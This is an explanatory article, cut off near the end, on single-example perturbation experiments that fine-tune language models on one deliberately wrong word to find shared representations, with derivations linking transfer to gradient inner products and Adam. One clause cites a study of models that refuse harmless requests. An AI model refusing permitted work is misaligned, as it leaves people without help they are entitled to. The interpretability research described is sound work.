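# Single-example unsupervised interventions for finding representations in language models

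## What a representation is and how researchers look for one

Single-example unsupervised interventions are experiments on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher alters a model using one piece of text, without labeling the text's category, and then measures which other texts the alteration affects. The aim is to find out which categories the model has formed, for instance whether it represents the "-er" of "teacher" differently from the "-er" of "taller", or whether its representations of questions and relative clauses have something in common. Nobody programs such categories into a language model, so any that exist arose in training as a by-product of predicting words, which is why linguists care about them. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) treats language models as test cases for an old dispute about how much grammar a learner can pick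 up from experience alone.

### How a language model computes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Merry" may be a single token, while "merrier" takes two or more. Given a text with a position to fill, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers usually take the natural logarithm of this probability, called the log-probability, which is 0 for certainty and falls as the token becomes less likely. A probability of 0.5 gives about −0.69, and 0.01 gives about −4.6. Logarithms turn products into sums and ratios into differences, so if "duck" has a log-probability of −1 at some position and the nonsense word "glam" has −11, the difference of 10 means that "duck" is about 22,000 times as probable.

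Between input and output lie the layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token starts as a long list of numbers, a vector, and each layer adds something to it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions, so the vector at "duck" can reflect a neighbouring "quacks". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the running total, called the residual stream, as a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to.

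Activations are the numbers a language model computes at each layer while it reads a particular text. Weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they stay fixed while it reads. The same weights produce different activations for "A duck quacks" and "roast duck". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes activations as temporary states of one computation and weights as the more permanent store of what the model has learned.

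Training sets the weights, which start out random. A formula called the loss scores how badly the model's predictions fit the training text. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and in its simplest form a training step moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

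Fine-tuning means taking further steps of this kind after a model has finished its main training. Fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose such as spam detection typically takes a few thousand examples, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), whereas Rozner and Shain use a single example.

Models also differ in which words they can use to make a prediction. An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it. A masked model fills a gap using the words on both sides, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) present as a second training paradigm in *Speech and Language Processing*. In "A ___ quacks", a masked model can use "quacks" to give "duck" a high probability, whereas an autoregressive model has only "A", which almost any noun could follow. The field has generally shifted to autoregressive models (*Seq vs Seq*, 2025), but masked models suit some questions better. Rozner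 and Shain use masked models (RoBERTa, ModernBERT and GPT-BERT) to study word endings and word senses, since the words that settle the sense of "duck" often come after it. They use the autoregressive Pythia 1.4B to study sentence structure, where the preceding words are enough.

### What it would mean to represent a category

"Duck" can name an animal ("A duck quacks"), a food ("The duck came with plum sauce") or an action ("Duck when you reach the low beam"). A model that represents the animal sense must have something inside it that is present for the animal sentences and not for the others. People differ on how much more the word "representation" implies. In machine learning it often means any activation, as Harding (2023) points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, while philosophers of cognitive science reserve it for something that helps to explain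 why a system succeeds or fails at its task. In the stronger sense, which is the one that matters for linguistics, a representation is an internal state or structure that a model uses for all cases of one category. This definition combines three claims: that the information is present, that the model uses it, and that the model shares it across cases.

Presence is the weakest of them. Suppose that the activations at "duck" differ between animal, food and action sentences regularly enough for an outsider to tell the sense from the numbers alone. Harding makes this exact with a quantity called mutual information:

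I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here Z is the sense and h is the activations. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the sense before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With three equally common senses, H(Z) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a classifier predicts the sense from the activations with an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences, then the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.2 bits, sampling error aside, and the activations carry at least 1.38 bits about the sense. A classifier could achieve this even if the model has no category for duck-the-animal, because the activations at "duck" reflect the neighbouring words, and the classifier could sort the sentences by whether "pond" or "sauce" appears nearby.

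Whether a model uses information is a causal question, because some of what a classifier can read off the activations may be left over from earlier processing and have no effect on anything later. *Use and usability* (2026) makes the same point about brains, where information in one area that never reaches the rest of the system plays no part in producing behaviour. Harding proposes a counterfactual test, in which researchers remove the information about the property, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and see whether the model does its task worse. Removing only that information is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties at once. An attempt to erase whether a noun is singular or plural could also damage information about the structure of the sentence. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere,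 so a null result is also hard to interpret.

Harding adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. If a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, it may have misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. Philosophers disagree about whether this condition is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions similar to Harding's on information and use, but leaves out misrepresentation on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

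A model could use information about the sense of "duck" without having a category. It might handle "duck" before "quacks" with one set of associations and "duck" before "led her ducklings" with another, with both sets affecting its output but no connection between them. Sharing means that the model uses the same internal structure in all the animal sentences. Barez and colleagues include this when they define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information" that remains identifiable across contexts.

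Rozner and Shain test this claim. They call representations "conduits for learning", meaning that a change to a shared structure should show up wherever the model uses that structure. If they corrupt "duck" in one animal sentence, the other animal sentences should be affected too, while the food and action sentences should mostly stay the same. Other outcomes would be just as informative. If every "duck" changed regardless of sense, the model would seem to treat the word as one thing. If the animal and food sentences changed together and the action sentences did not, the model might be grouping by part of speech.

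Rozner and Shain assume that if a model represents an abstraction, damage to the abstraction will spread selectively. The experimenter reasons in the other direction, from the observed spread to the abstraction, which is safe only after ruling out other causes of spread, such as words that two sentences happen to share.

### Probes, distributed alignment search and the trouble with labels

The main tool for finding such structure in language models has been the supervised probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a property off a model's activations. For "duck", a researcher would collect a few hundred sentences, label each one as animal, food or action, run the model on them and save the activations at "duck" from one layer. The probe is often just softmax(W·h + b), where h is the saved activation and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b,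 but not the model, until the probe predicts the labels well. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences that weren't used in training. A high score is evidence that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers this a general problem for probing.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced, goes further and intervenes. One can picture the activations at one position as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. DAS learns which direction or subspace of that space to swap between inputs so that the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, apply it to pairs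 such as "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The procedure runs the model on both, takes the component of the plural sentence's activations along a direction a, puts it in place of the same component in the singular sentence, and lets the model finish:

f(b) becomes f(b) + (f(s)·a − f(b)·a) a

Here f(b) stands for the activations of the singular sentence and f(s) for those of the plural one. The direction a starts out random, and gradient descent adjusts it, with the model's weights frozen, to make "are" as probable as possible after the swap. Because DAS measures a change in output, it gives evidence about whether the model uses the representation.

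Both methods have the researcher's hypothesis built into them. The labels fix which distinction the probe is trained to find, the target outputs fix which effect DAS is trained to produce, and the quantity that training improves later serves as evidence. A method trained to find a structure may therefore create it. A flexible enough probe can learn the distinction by itself, and Geiger and colleagues found that DAS can gain some control even over very wide networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This makes methods without labels attractive. If nothing in the procedure distinguishes animal ducks from food ducks, and the two still respond differently, then the difference came from the model or from the sentences. Leaving out the labels does not rule out the sentences as the source.

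### Changing weights and changing activations

Two quite different experiments fit the description "unsupervised intervention from a single example", and they are easy to confuse because both involve gradient descent.

One-example perturbation, Rozner and Shain's method, changes the model's weights. The researcher fine-tunes the model on one deliberately wrong example, such as "glam" for "duck" in "A duck quacks", generally for one to five steps. In their experiments, fine-tuning can change every weight. The researcher then gives the altered model other sentences and compares its probabilities with those of the original. The activations for these sentences also differ, but only because the weights have changed.

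A second family of methods leaves the weights alone and adds something to the activations, usually a steering vector, which is a list of numbers added at some layer to change the output. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (Mack and Turner, 2024) starts from one prompt and uses gradient descent to search for the vector of fixed length that, when added at an early layer, most changes the activations at a later layer. Gradient descent adjusts only the vector, so removing it restores the original model. Mack and Turner also try a variant that modifies the MLP output weights of one layer, again to produce a large change at a later layer. This variant changes the weights, but it differs from perturbation because the model isn't trained to learn a wrong word.

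The two methods are unsupervised in different ways. One-example perturbation has a target, since the loss rewards "glam" and penalises "duck", but it has no category label. Nothing in the training marks this duck as an animal or indicates how far the change should generalise. The researcher uses labels only afterwards, grouping the test sentences by sense to see whether the effect matches that grouping. Mack and Turner's method lacks even a target word. It searches for a large effect of any kind, and the researcher has to read the model's output to learn what the effect is.

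"Single-example" means that each alteration is made using one example, though a study may use many. Rozner and Shain train on one example and measure the result on many, then repeat this for other training examples, so a full experiment produces a grid of effects. Mack and Turner search on one prompt but can get many vectors from it, because different random starting points can lead to different vectors. They then try some of these vectors on other prompts.

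A single-example method is not necessarily unsupervised. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs* (Dunefsky and Cohan, 2025) also optimises a steering vector on one training example, but it targets a behaviour chosen in advance. Unsupervised methods can also use many examples. Arora and colleagues include principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, among their unsupervised methods, and they fit it on 400 examples per task.

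The two interventions also differ in what researchers can learn from a positive result. If a model is taught something wrong about one instance of "duck" and the error spreads to other instances, that is evidence that they share a representation, but Rozner and Shain acknowledge that it does not reveal how the model encodes the word's senses or how to control them. A steering vector has a known layer and direction, and its effect on the output shows that later layers respond to that direction. One prompt cannot establish whether the direction corresponds to a category that a linguist would recognise.

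## How training on one example reveals shared representations

### The remapping, the loss and transfer

One-example perturbation starts from a remapping, Rozner and Shain's term for a pair of strings, one original and one altered. Each string has a critical region, the word or words that change, and a context, which is everything else. In the remapping from "A duck quacks" to "A glam quacks", which can be written as "A duck quacks" [duck → glam], the critical regions are "duck" and "glam", and both strings have the context "A ___ quacks". The formal definition lets the contexts differ too, but Rozner and Shain keep them as similar as they can, because a remapping from "A duck quacks" to "Feed the dog" would probably be meaningless.

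The researcher trains the model on one remapping and tests it on others. Training minimises this loss:

loss = log p(original | context) − log p(altered | context)

The margin is the negative of the training loss. It equals the log-probability of the altered critical region minus that of the original one, so training raises it. Rozner and Shain run both strings through the model in one batch, reverse the sign of the gradient for the original word, and update all the weights together. They call the example "adversarial", meaning only that it is deliberately wrong. In machine learning, the word usually suggests an attacker searching for inputs that fool a model.

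With masked models, the target position stays masked during both training and testing, so the model never receives the word "duck" as input in these sentences. Training corrupts the model's inference of the word from the surrounding words. Any structure the method detects is therefore one the model uses for that inference, and it may differ from the structure the model uses when the word is in the input.

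Training lasts only one to five steps. The loss has no lowest point, since log p(duck) can fall without limit, and Rozner and Shain report that too many steps or too high a learning rate can wreck the model's behaviour. After training, the researcher computes the margin of a test remapping, such as "The duck led her ducklings" [duck → glam], in the original model and in the altered one. Transfer is the difference:

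transfer = margin after training − margin before training

Writing p for the original model's probabilities and p̃ for the altered model's, this is the same as

transfer = log [ p̃(altered)/p(altered) × p(original)/p̃(original) ]

The odds ratio in square brackets compares the odds of "glam" against "duck" after training with those before training. The researcher then restores the original weights and repeats the procedure with another training remapping.

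Transfer is evidence about representations only if, as already assumed, damage to a shared representation mainly affects whatever else uses it. This assumption is as much about learning as about representation, because a training step on one sentence has to cause the damage to another.

### The duck example in numbers

Suppose a researcher trains a model on "A duck quacks" [duck → glam], then tests it in two other contexts, one that calls for the animal and one that calls for the food. The probabilities in this table are invented.

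| Test context | "glam" before | "glam" after | "duck" before | "duck" after | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ___ led her ducklings | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.83 |
| The ___ came with plum sauce | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

In the animal context, "glam" becomes 100 times as probable and "duck" falls by a factor of 1.25, so the odds of "glam" against "duck" rise by a factor of 125, whose natural log is about 4.83. In the food context, the probability of "glam" doubles and that of "duck" falls only from 0.3 to 0.29, so the odds rise by a factor of 2 × 0.3/0.29, or about 2.07, whose natural log is about 0.73.

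Even after the larger change, the model still assigns "duck" 4,000 times the probability of "glam" in the animal context, so someone reading its generated text would not notice the change. Transfer is a sensitive measure because it uses a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand counts the same as a rise from 0.01 to 1.

The food context also shows some transfer, which is expected because training a model to produce "glam" in one place may make it slightly more likely to produce it everywhere. The gap between 4.83 and 0.73 suggests a distinction between the senses, but it would have to hold across many sentences to be convincing.

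Transfer can also be positive without "glam" becoming any more probable. If "glam" stayed at 0.000001 and "duck" fell from 0.5 to 0.05, transfer would be log 10, or about 2.30. The loss could cause this because it pushes one word down as well as pushing another up. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, studied direct preference optimisation, a training method that similarly favours one response over another, and found that running it for too long makes even the favoured response less likely. A researcher can avoid misreading such a change by reporting the two log-probabilities separately.

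### What one small step measures

For a small step of plain gradient descent, a short derivation gives transfer in terms of quantities that exist before any training. Let g be the gradient of the training margin, a list with one entry for each weight, let g′ be the gradient of the test margin, and let η be the learning rate. Since the loss is the negative of the training margin, one step of gradient descent gives

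new weights = old weights + ηg

To a first approximation, the test margin changes by the sum, over all weights, of each weight's movement times the test margin's sensitivity to that weight. Each weight moves by η times its entry in g, so

transfer ≈ η (g · g′)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The inner product g · g′ is an entry of the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of such products for pairs of inputs. The name comes from a theory of infinitely wide networks, and "empirical" means that the gradients come from an actual network with its actual weights.

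In a toy model with three weights, suppose that g is (4, −1, 1) for "A duck quacks", and that g′ is (2, −2, 1) for another animal sentence and (1, 2, −1) for a food sentence. The inner product is 8 + 2 + 1 = 11 for the two animal sentences and 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 for the duck and food sentences. With a learning rate of 0.01, transfer is about 0.11 to the other animal sentence and 0.01 to the food sentence. Changing any one weight moves both animal margins in the same direction, so a training step that raises the duck margin also raises the other. The food margin depends on the same three weights, but that step raises it through the first weight and lowers it through the other two, which cancels most of the gain.

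The inner product also breaks down by layer. Most weights in a transformer belong to matrices that turn one vector of activations, u, into another. For a single position in each text, such a matrix contributes

(u · u′) × (s · s′)

to g · g′, where u and u′ are the activations entering the matrix for the two texts, and s and s′ say how fast each margin would change with each number leaving it. With several positions, one adds up this product over all pairs of positions. The contribution is large only if the two texts produce similar activations at that point and the later layers use the result in a similar way. This matches the definition of a representation quite well, since it combines information that is present with information that the model uses, and requires both to be common to the two sentences. It does not say why the activations are similar. They might be similar because both sentences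 are about the animal, or because both contain the word "pond".

### Why different words make a stricter test

The last matrix in the model deserves separate treatment, because there the words themselves can produce transfer. A language model gives each vocabulary word a score, the dot product of that word's output weights w with the final activation vector h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When "duck" and "glam" are single tokens in the same context, the normalising part of softmax cancels, and the margin is just the difference between their scores:

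margin = w(glam) · h − w(duck) · h

The gradient of this margin is h for the output weights of "glam", −h for those of "duck", and zero for every other word's. If the test remapping is also [duck → glam], with final activations h′, its gradient is h′ and −h′ in the same two places. The output weights therefore contribute

h · h′ + (−h) · (−h′) = 2 (h · h′)

to the inner product, which is twice the dot product of the vectors entering the output layer. Some models add to each word's score an adjustable number, called a bias, that does not depend on the context. Biases contribute a further 2 whatever the two sentences are, which is one way for "glam" to become more probable everywhere.

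This calculation assumes that the model's output weights are separate from its input embeddings. Many models use the same weights for both, but the result still holds for them if neither "duck" nor "glam" appears in either context.

When the training and test remappings use the same words, part of the transfer is a similarity between the final activations h and h′ that a researcher could have computed without training anything. This similarity is a real effect of the model's computation, but it can be positive for two sentences that have no category in common if h and h′ point in roughly the same direction.

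When the remappings have no words in common, this part vanishes because the training gradient is zero for the output weights of both test words. Any transfer then has to pass through the earlier layers. In Rozner and Shain's experiments on word senses, every remapping of a given word uses the same pair, for instance [duck → glam]. In their experiments on sentence structure, the training and test pairs use different words. They might train on "I know who the man liked." [. → him], where a pronoun wrongly replaces the full stop, and test on "Who the man liked was" [was → it]. Their experiments on word endings fall in between, because two different words can still end in the same token, "-er". In their untrained models, transfer appears almost only between words that share such a token, roughly as the calculation would suggest.

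Using different words in the two pairs does not remove every effect of the words. The output layer passes the difference w(altered) − w(original) back to the rest of the network, and two pairs with no word in common can still have similar differences. For example, "him" and "it" are both pronouns and may well have similar output weights, so a remapping towards one could affect a remapping towards the other because both call for a pronoun.

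### The learning-dynamics decomposition

Ren and Sutherland study a more general version of the same question, namely how training on one example changes the model's predictions on another. Their result gives the change in the log-probabilities of all the possible outputs y for a test input x′ after one step of training on x:

Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x)

π denotes the model's probabilities. G measures how the loss on the training example changes with each output score. In ordinary training on a correct answer, G is the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the correct answer and 0 elsewhere. K is the empirical neural tangent kernel for the scores, a matrix whose entries measure how much raising one score for x also raises each score for x′. A adjusts for the fact that probabilities must sum to 1. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which applies the decomposition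 to models that refuse harmless requests, gives the error as proportional to the squared learning rate and to the squared size of the training example's score gradients.

Ren's thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), illustrates the decomposition with a classifier of handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 makes the classifier more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but hardly changes its predictions for a 0. G determines how strong the update is, and K determines how much it affects each image. Ren interprets K as a model-specific measure of similarity, and finds that in this case it usually agrees with human judgements of which digits look alike.

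Rozner and Shain's loss and measure turn out to simplify this. With single-token words in one context, the loss is the score of "duck" minus the score of "glam", so G is 1 for "duck", −1 for "glam" and 0 for everything else. In ordinary training G shrinks as the model learns the answer, but here it stays the same however far training goes, which is another way of seeing why the procedure needs a limit on steps. A also drops out, because it shifts all the log-probabilities for x′ by the same amount and the margin is a difference between two of them. Four entries of K remain:

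transfer ≈ η [K(glam, glam) − K(glam, duck) − K(duck, glam) + K(duck, duck)]

The first word in each bracket is the one whose score changes in the test context, and the second is the one whose score the training step pushes. This is the same inner product g · g′, written in terms of scores.

The simplification makes confident and uncertain predictions easier to compare. Ren finds that the influence of one digit on another is not strictly symmetric and attributes this to A and G, which depend on how confident the model already is about each input. Using margins and plain gradient descent removes both terms. Critical regions of several tokens are more complicated, because Ren's version for language models adds up the effects of every training token on every test token. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* avoids this by using only the first token.

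### How Adam breaks the symmetry

Since g · g′ equals g′ · g, plain gradient descent should give the same transfer from one remapping to another as in the opposite direction, at least for small steps. Rozner and Shain use a different training rule, AdamW, which is a variant of the common optimiser Adam. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step there is only one gradient to average, so the division leaves only its sign. Each weight moves up or down by the learning rate, whether its gradient was large or tiny, and transfer becomes

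transfer ≈ η (sign(g) · g′)

where g still belongs to the training remapping. (AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly, which on the first step does not depend on the training example.) Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, derive this formula for the early stage of training with Adam and call it the asymmetric SignGD kernel. *MLP Fusion* (2023) adopts it as an approximation for short fine-tuning in general.

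The three-weight example shows how much the optimiser can matter. The gradients are (4, −1, 1) and (2, −2, 1) for the two animal sentences and (1, 2, −1) for the food sentence, and the learning rate is still 0.01.

| Trained on | Tested on | Plain gradient descent | First step of Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal 1 | Animal 2 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Animal 2 | Animal 1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Animal 1 | Food | 0.01 | −0.02 |
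| Food | Animal 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With Adam, transfer between an animal sentence and the food sentence changes sign depending on the direction. The three-weight example exaggerates this effect. In a real model, the sum runs over a hundred million weights or more, so many such discrepancies may average out, but there is no reason for them to disappear entirely. A grid of transfers made with Adam therefore has two different numbers for each pair of items, one for each direction. Rozner and Shain average the two before fitting their regression on word endings, but keep them separate when they compute clusterability.

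If training on questions affects relative clauses more than training on relative clauses affects questions, the cause might only be that the margins for relative clauses have larger gradients, since Adam discards the size of the training gradient but not that of the test gradient. The difference is therefore not enough to show that questions are more basic.

### How far the approximation holds

The derivation covers one small step, but Rozner and Shain take up to five, and the changes they measure are not always small. If the gradients barely changed from step to step, five steps would have about five times the effect of one. Malladi and colleagues tested this kind of assumption on RoBERTa-base, one of the masked models that Rozner and Shain use. They fine-tuned it on 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label, and checked whether a first-order approximation described the change in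 the model's output and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Both held consistently in 8 of the 14 tasks, though the first-order approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which is a rather generous threshold.

It is unclear from this evidence whether the approximation holds for perturbation. Perturbation takes far fewer steps than ordinary fine-tuning, and the approximation did best when Malladi and colleagues phrased the task as filling in a masked word, as perturbation does with masked models. However, their theoretical explanation is that a model already good at a task needs to change only a little to do it better. This doesn't carry over to a model that has to produce "glam" for "duck", which is as bad at its task as it could be. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) shows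 that fine-tuning becomes equivalent to learning with the neural tangent kernel if training includes a penalty for moving away from the original weights. Perturbation has no such penalty and relies on a small learning rate and few steps to stay close to those weights.

Some evidence also suggests that longer training would change what transfer means. Ren fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 prompts with preferred answers and tracked the probabilities of other answers to the same prompts. Rewordings of the trained answer became more probable at first and then less probable. His explanation is that their similarity to the trained answer raises their probability early on, but this effect weakens as the model becomes confident in the exact answer, and competition for probability then makes them less likely. Someone who measured only at the end might conclude that the model treats a sentence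 and its paraphrase as unrelated.

Perturbation remains valid when the approximation fails, because the researcher measures the actual change in the margin without computing a gradient product. But the result becomes harder to explain. Transfer reflects how the original model works when the steps are small, and increasingly reflects a model altered by training as they get larger.

### What "no geometric assumptions" means

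Rozner and Shain say that perturbation makes no assumptions about the geometry of a model's hidden states. This is true of activations, because the researcher doesn't have to choose a layer or a direction. Linear DAS can find a category only if it corresponds to a direction or subspace at the place where the researcher looks. If the animal sense of "duck" lay along a curve, or in a different place in every layer, a training step that damaged the model's handling of one animal sentence could still damage its handling of another.

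But transfer does depend on the geometry chosen for the weights. Plain gradient descent treats a change of 0.01 in one weight as equivalent to a change of 0.01 in any other, and that equivalence depends on how the network is parameterized. Suppose we replace a weight w with 2v, where v is a new weight with half the value. The network computes the same function, with the same activations at every layer. But every margin is twice as sensitive to v as it was to w, so this weight's contribution to g · g′ becomes four times as large. Under Adam, its contribution to transfer doubles. Two models that behave identically on every text can therefore give different transfers.

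Some changes in how training adjusts the weights do not have this effect. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by keeping each weight matrix fixed and training two much thinner matrices whose product is added to it. Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA gives nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning if the thin matrices are wide enough, provided that training uses plain gradient descent and is well described by the kernel. A pattern of transfer that persists after a change of optimiser or a switch to LoRA is more likely to reflect what the model has learned than one that appears with only one set-up.

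The dependence matters more when comparing raw transfer between models than when comparing sentence pairs within one model, where every pair shares the same parameterisation and optimiser. A transfer of 3 in RoBERTa and 1.5 in ModernBERT doesn't mean that RoBERTa represents the category twice as strongly, especially because Rozner and Shain choose a different learning rate for each model.

### Earlier uses of the same idea

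The idea of measuring similarity by training on one input and watching another is older than its application to grammar. He and Su (2019), in *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks*, call a classifier locally elastic if a training step on one input changes its predictions a lot for similar inputs and only a little for dissimilar ones. A step on a picture of an Egyptian cat should affect a Persian cat more than a truck. Their main measure is

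similarity(x, x′) = |change in prediction at x′| / |change in prediction at x|

where x is the input used for training. Dividing by the change at x corrects for the fact that some inputs produce bigger updates than others, a correction that transfer doesn't include. Their other measure divides by the learning rate and the slope of the loss instead, and approximates the inner product of gradients derived above.

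On artificial data, He and Su measured how much a training step on one point changed the predictions at other points, and compared the relative change with the distance between the points along a curved shape. For networks with nonlinear units, the correlation between relative change and distance was −0.97 on one shape and −0.92 on another, so predictions changed less at more distant points. For linear networks of the same size, the correlations were −0.48 and −0.14. In a linear classifier, a step on one point can strongly affect the prediction at a point far away. In a two-layer network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, the effect also depends on how many units are active for both inputs. He and Su suggest that similar inputs activate more of the same units.

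They then used the measure to find classes that nobody had labelled. In one experiment they trained a network to separate a mixed group of 5s and 9s from a group of other digits. The labels did not distinguish the 5s from the 9s, but the effects of each update on the other images did. A standard clustering algorithm separated the two digits with 89.3% accuracy when applied to the resulting grid of similarities, compared with 56.3% when applied to the images themselves and 50% for guessing. Perturbation, which came later, has a similar design, in that training doesn't specify the distinction of interest and the researcher looks for it in the pattern of side effects.

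The results were uneven, though. For 3s and 5s, the same measure scored only 50.3%, while clustering the images directly scored 69.0%. On colour photographs of animals and vehicles, the best of four variants scored only 53.5% to 63.0%, depending on the pair of classes. He and Su also found that the method worked better from trained weights than from random ones, which fits the view that the similarities come at least partly from what the network has learned.

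Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) provide a closer precedent for language models, with more discouraging results. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, they trained networks on single examples and recorded the change in loss on others. A small image classifier behaved much as the kernel account predicts. Its influences were nearly symmetric, and training on one digit mostly affected other images of that digit. They then trained Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, on statements about invented things. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was no more likely to produce "A is bigger than C" than "C is bigger than A". Influence in Phi-3 was generally asymmetric, but the asymmetry did not follow the logic of the statements, and they concluded that it depended strongly on words and only weakly on meaning.

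This result is compatible with Rozner and Shain's, because the two studies measured different things. Matelsky and colleagues scored whole sentences, so every word shared by a training sentence and a test sentence could contribute to the result. A margin compares two candidates in the same context, which cancels some of that contribution. Matelsky and colleagues also tested whether a model draws inferences from a new fact, which requires much more than having a category for animal ducks. But their result shows that when a language model learns from one example, the effect can spread along shared words, so a researcher looking for a category has to choose sentences that separate membership in the category from shared words.

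## Choosing the example, the test items and the training settings

### What to change and what to keep

The meaning of a result depends heavily on the choice of remapping. Rozner and Shain keep the context the same and change only the critical region. If the contexts also differed, training could raise the margin by altering the model's response to either one, and it would be hard to tell which part of the example had spread. To compare the "-er" of "taller" with the "-er" of "teacher", they remove the ending, as in "The man was taller than the boy" [taller → tall].

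They judge such designs by clusterability, or AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that a pair of items from the same class shows more transfer than a pair from different classes, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. With 98 sentences and RoBERTa-large, the standard design scores 0.889. The other rows of this table give the scores after they changed part of the design. The first column of scores also covers pairs that mix a single-token word with a multi-token one.

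| Training | All words | Single-token words | Multi-token words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: raise "tall", lower "taller" | 0.889 | 0.981 | 0.796 |
| Raise "tall" only | 0.831 | 0.963 | 0.755 |
| Standard, but without context | 0.792 | 0.995 | 0.681 |
| Raise "blue", lower "taller" | 0.767 | 0.836 | 0.738 |
| Raise "blue" only | 0.743 | 0.782 | 0.717 |
| Raise "talleze", lower "taller" | 0.709 | 0.794 | 0.665 |

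Raising "tall" without lowering "taller" drops what Rozner and Shain call the contrastive part of the loss, leaving ordinary training on a wrong word. One advantage is that the loss can't fall below zero, so it can't decrease without limit. But the classes separate less well. Among single-token words, the average gap in transfer between same-class and different-class pairs shrinks from 3.24 to 1.96, plausibly because "taller" is the word with the ending and this version never acts on it directly.

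The row without context is the most surprising. The model receives only a masked position, so every single-token item gives it the same input and the training examples differ only in their words. Yet the classes separate almost perfectly for single-token words, with an AUC of 0.995. This is presumably because the difference between the output weights of "tall" and "taller" resembles the difference for "small" and "smaller" more than the one for "teach" and "teacher". When training only raises "blue", every example pushes the model towards the same word and none pushes "taller" or "teacher" down. Only the contexts can then distinguish the classes, and the AUC is 0.743.

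The contexts therefore do carry information about the class, but a high score in the standard design does not show that the model inferred the class from the sentence, because most of that information could have come from the pair of words. A researcher studying inference from context should use one replacement word throughout, and perhaps a more neutral one than "blue", which is an adjective like the comparatives.

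The invented suffix in the last row gives the lowest score. Rozner and Shain suggest that the model has no existing representation of words ending in "-eze" for the training to act on. They add that these words always take several tokens, and multi-token words score lower in every row of the table, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of novelty.

### The replacement word and the test sentences

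The experiments on word senses replace a word with the same substitute every time, such as "glam" for every "apple", so any difference between senses must come from the contexts. Rozner and Shain tried four substitutes with ModernBERT-large and got AUCs of 0.871 with "glam", 0.883 with "aaaa", 0.865 with "acuity" and 0.889 with "nonce". Two of the other three words did better than "glam", even though the training settings were tuned for "glam".

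The choice of replacement word seems to matter little as long as the word is unrelated to all of the senses. None of the four tests a related word. "Goose" would be a poor replacement for "duck", because it is already fairly likely in the animal sentences and unlikely where "duck" is a verb, so the items would differ before any training.

Rozner and Shain aimed for 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 20 nouns, divided equally between the noun's senses. Some senses were too rare, which left 1,606 sentences instead of 2,000, so they reweighted the AUC to make up for the imbalance. They also left out sentences in which the noun occurs more than once, a sensible precaution with masked models because a second, visible "apple" would almost reveal the hidden one.

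A less obvious problem is the word's position in the sentence. Many vocabularies have one token for a word with a space before it and another for the same word without a space, so "square" at the start of a sentence may be a different token from "square" in the middle. Rozner and Shain's grids for "square" have visible stripes at the sentences that begin with it, which a reader who saw only the grid might mistake for another sense of the word.

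### Which model to use, and how to score a word of several tokens

Experiments on word senses need a masked model, because an autoregressive one would have to predict "duck" in "The duck came with plum sauce" from "The" alone. Training on that prediction would distort the model's predictions after "The", which have nothing to do with food. Rozner and Shain regard this as a limitation of their current implementation, since most models in use are autoregressive. A researcher could partly avoid the problem by choosing sentences whose opening words already settle the sense, such as "At the pond we fed the ___", but the sample would be less natural.

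Multi-token words are harder to score with masked models, though. In an autoregressive model, a word's probability is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it, but masked models have no equivalent rule. The usual substitute is the pseudo-log-likelihood, which is computed by masking each token in turn, leaving all the others visible, and adding up the log-probabilities of the masked tokens. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) used it to choose between candidate outputs of speech recognition and translation systems, and found that it could match or beat scores from the autoregressive GPT-2.

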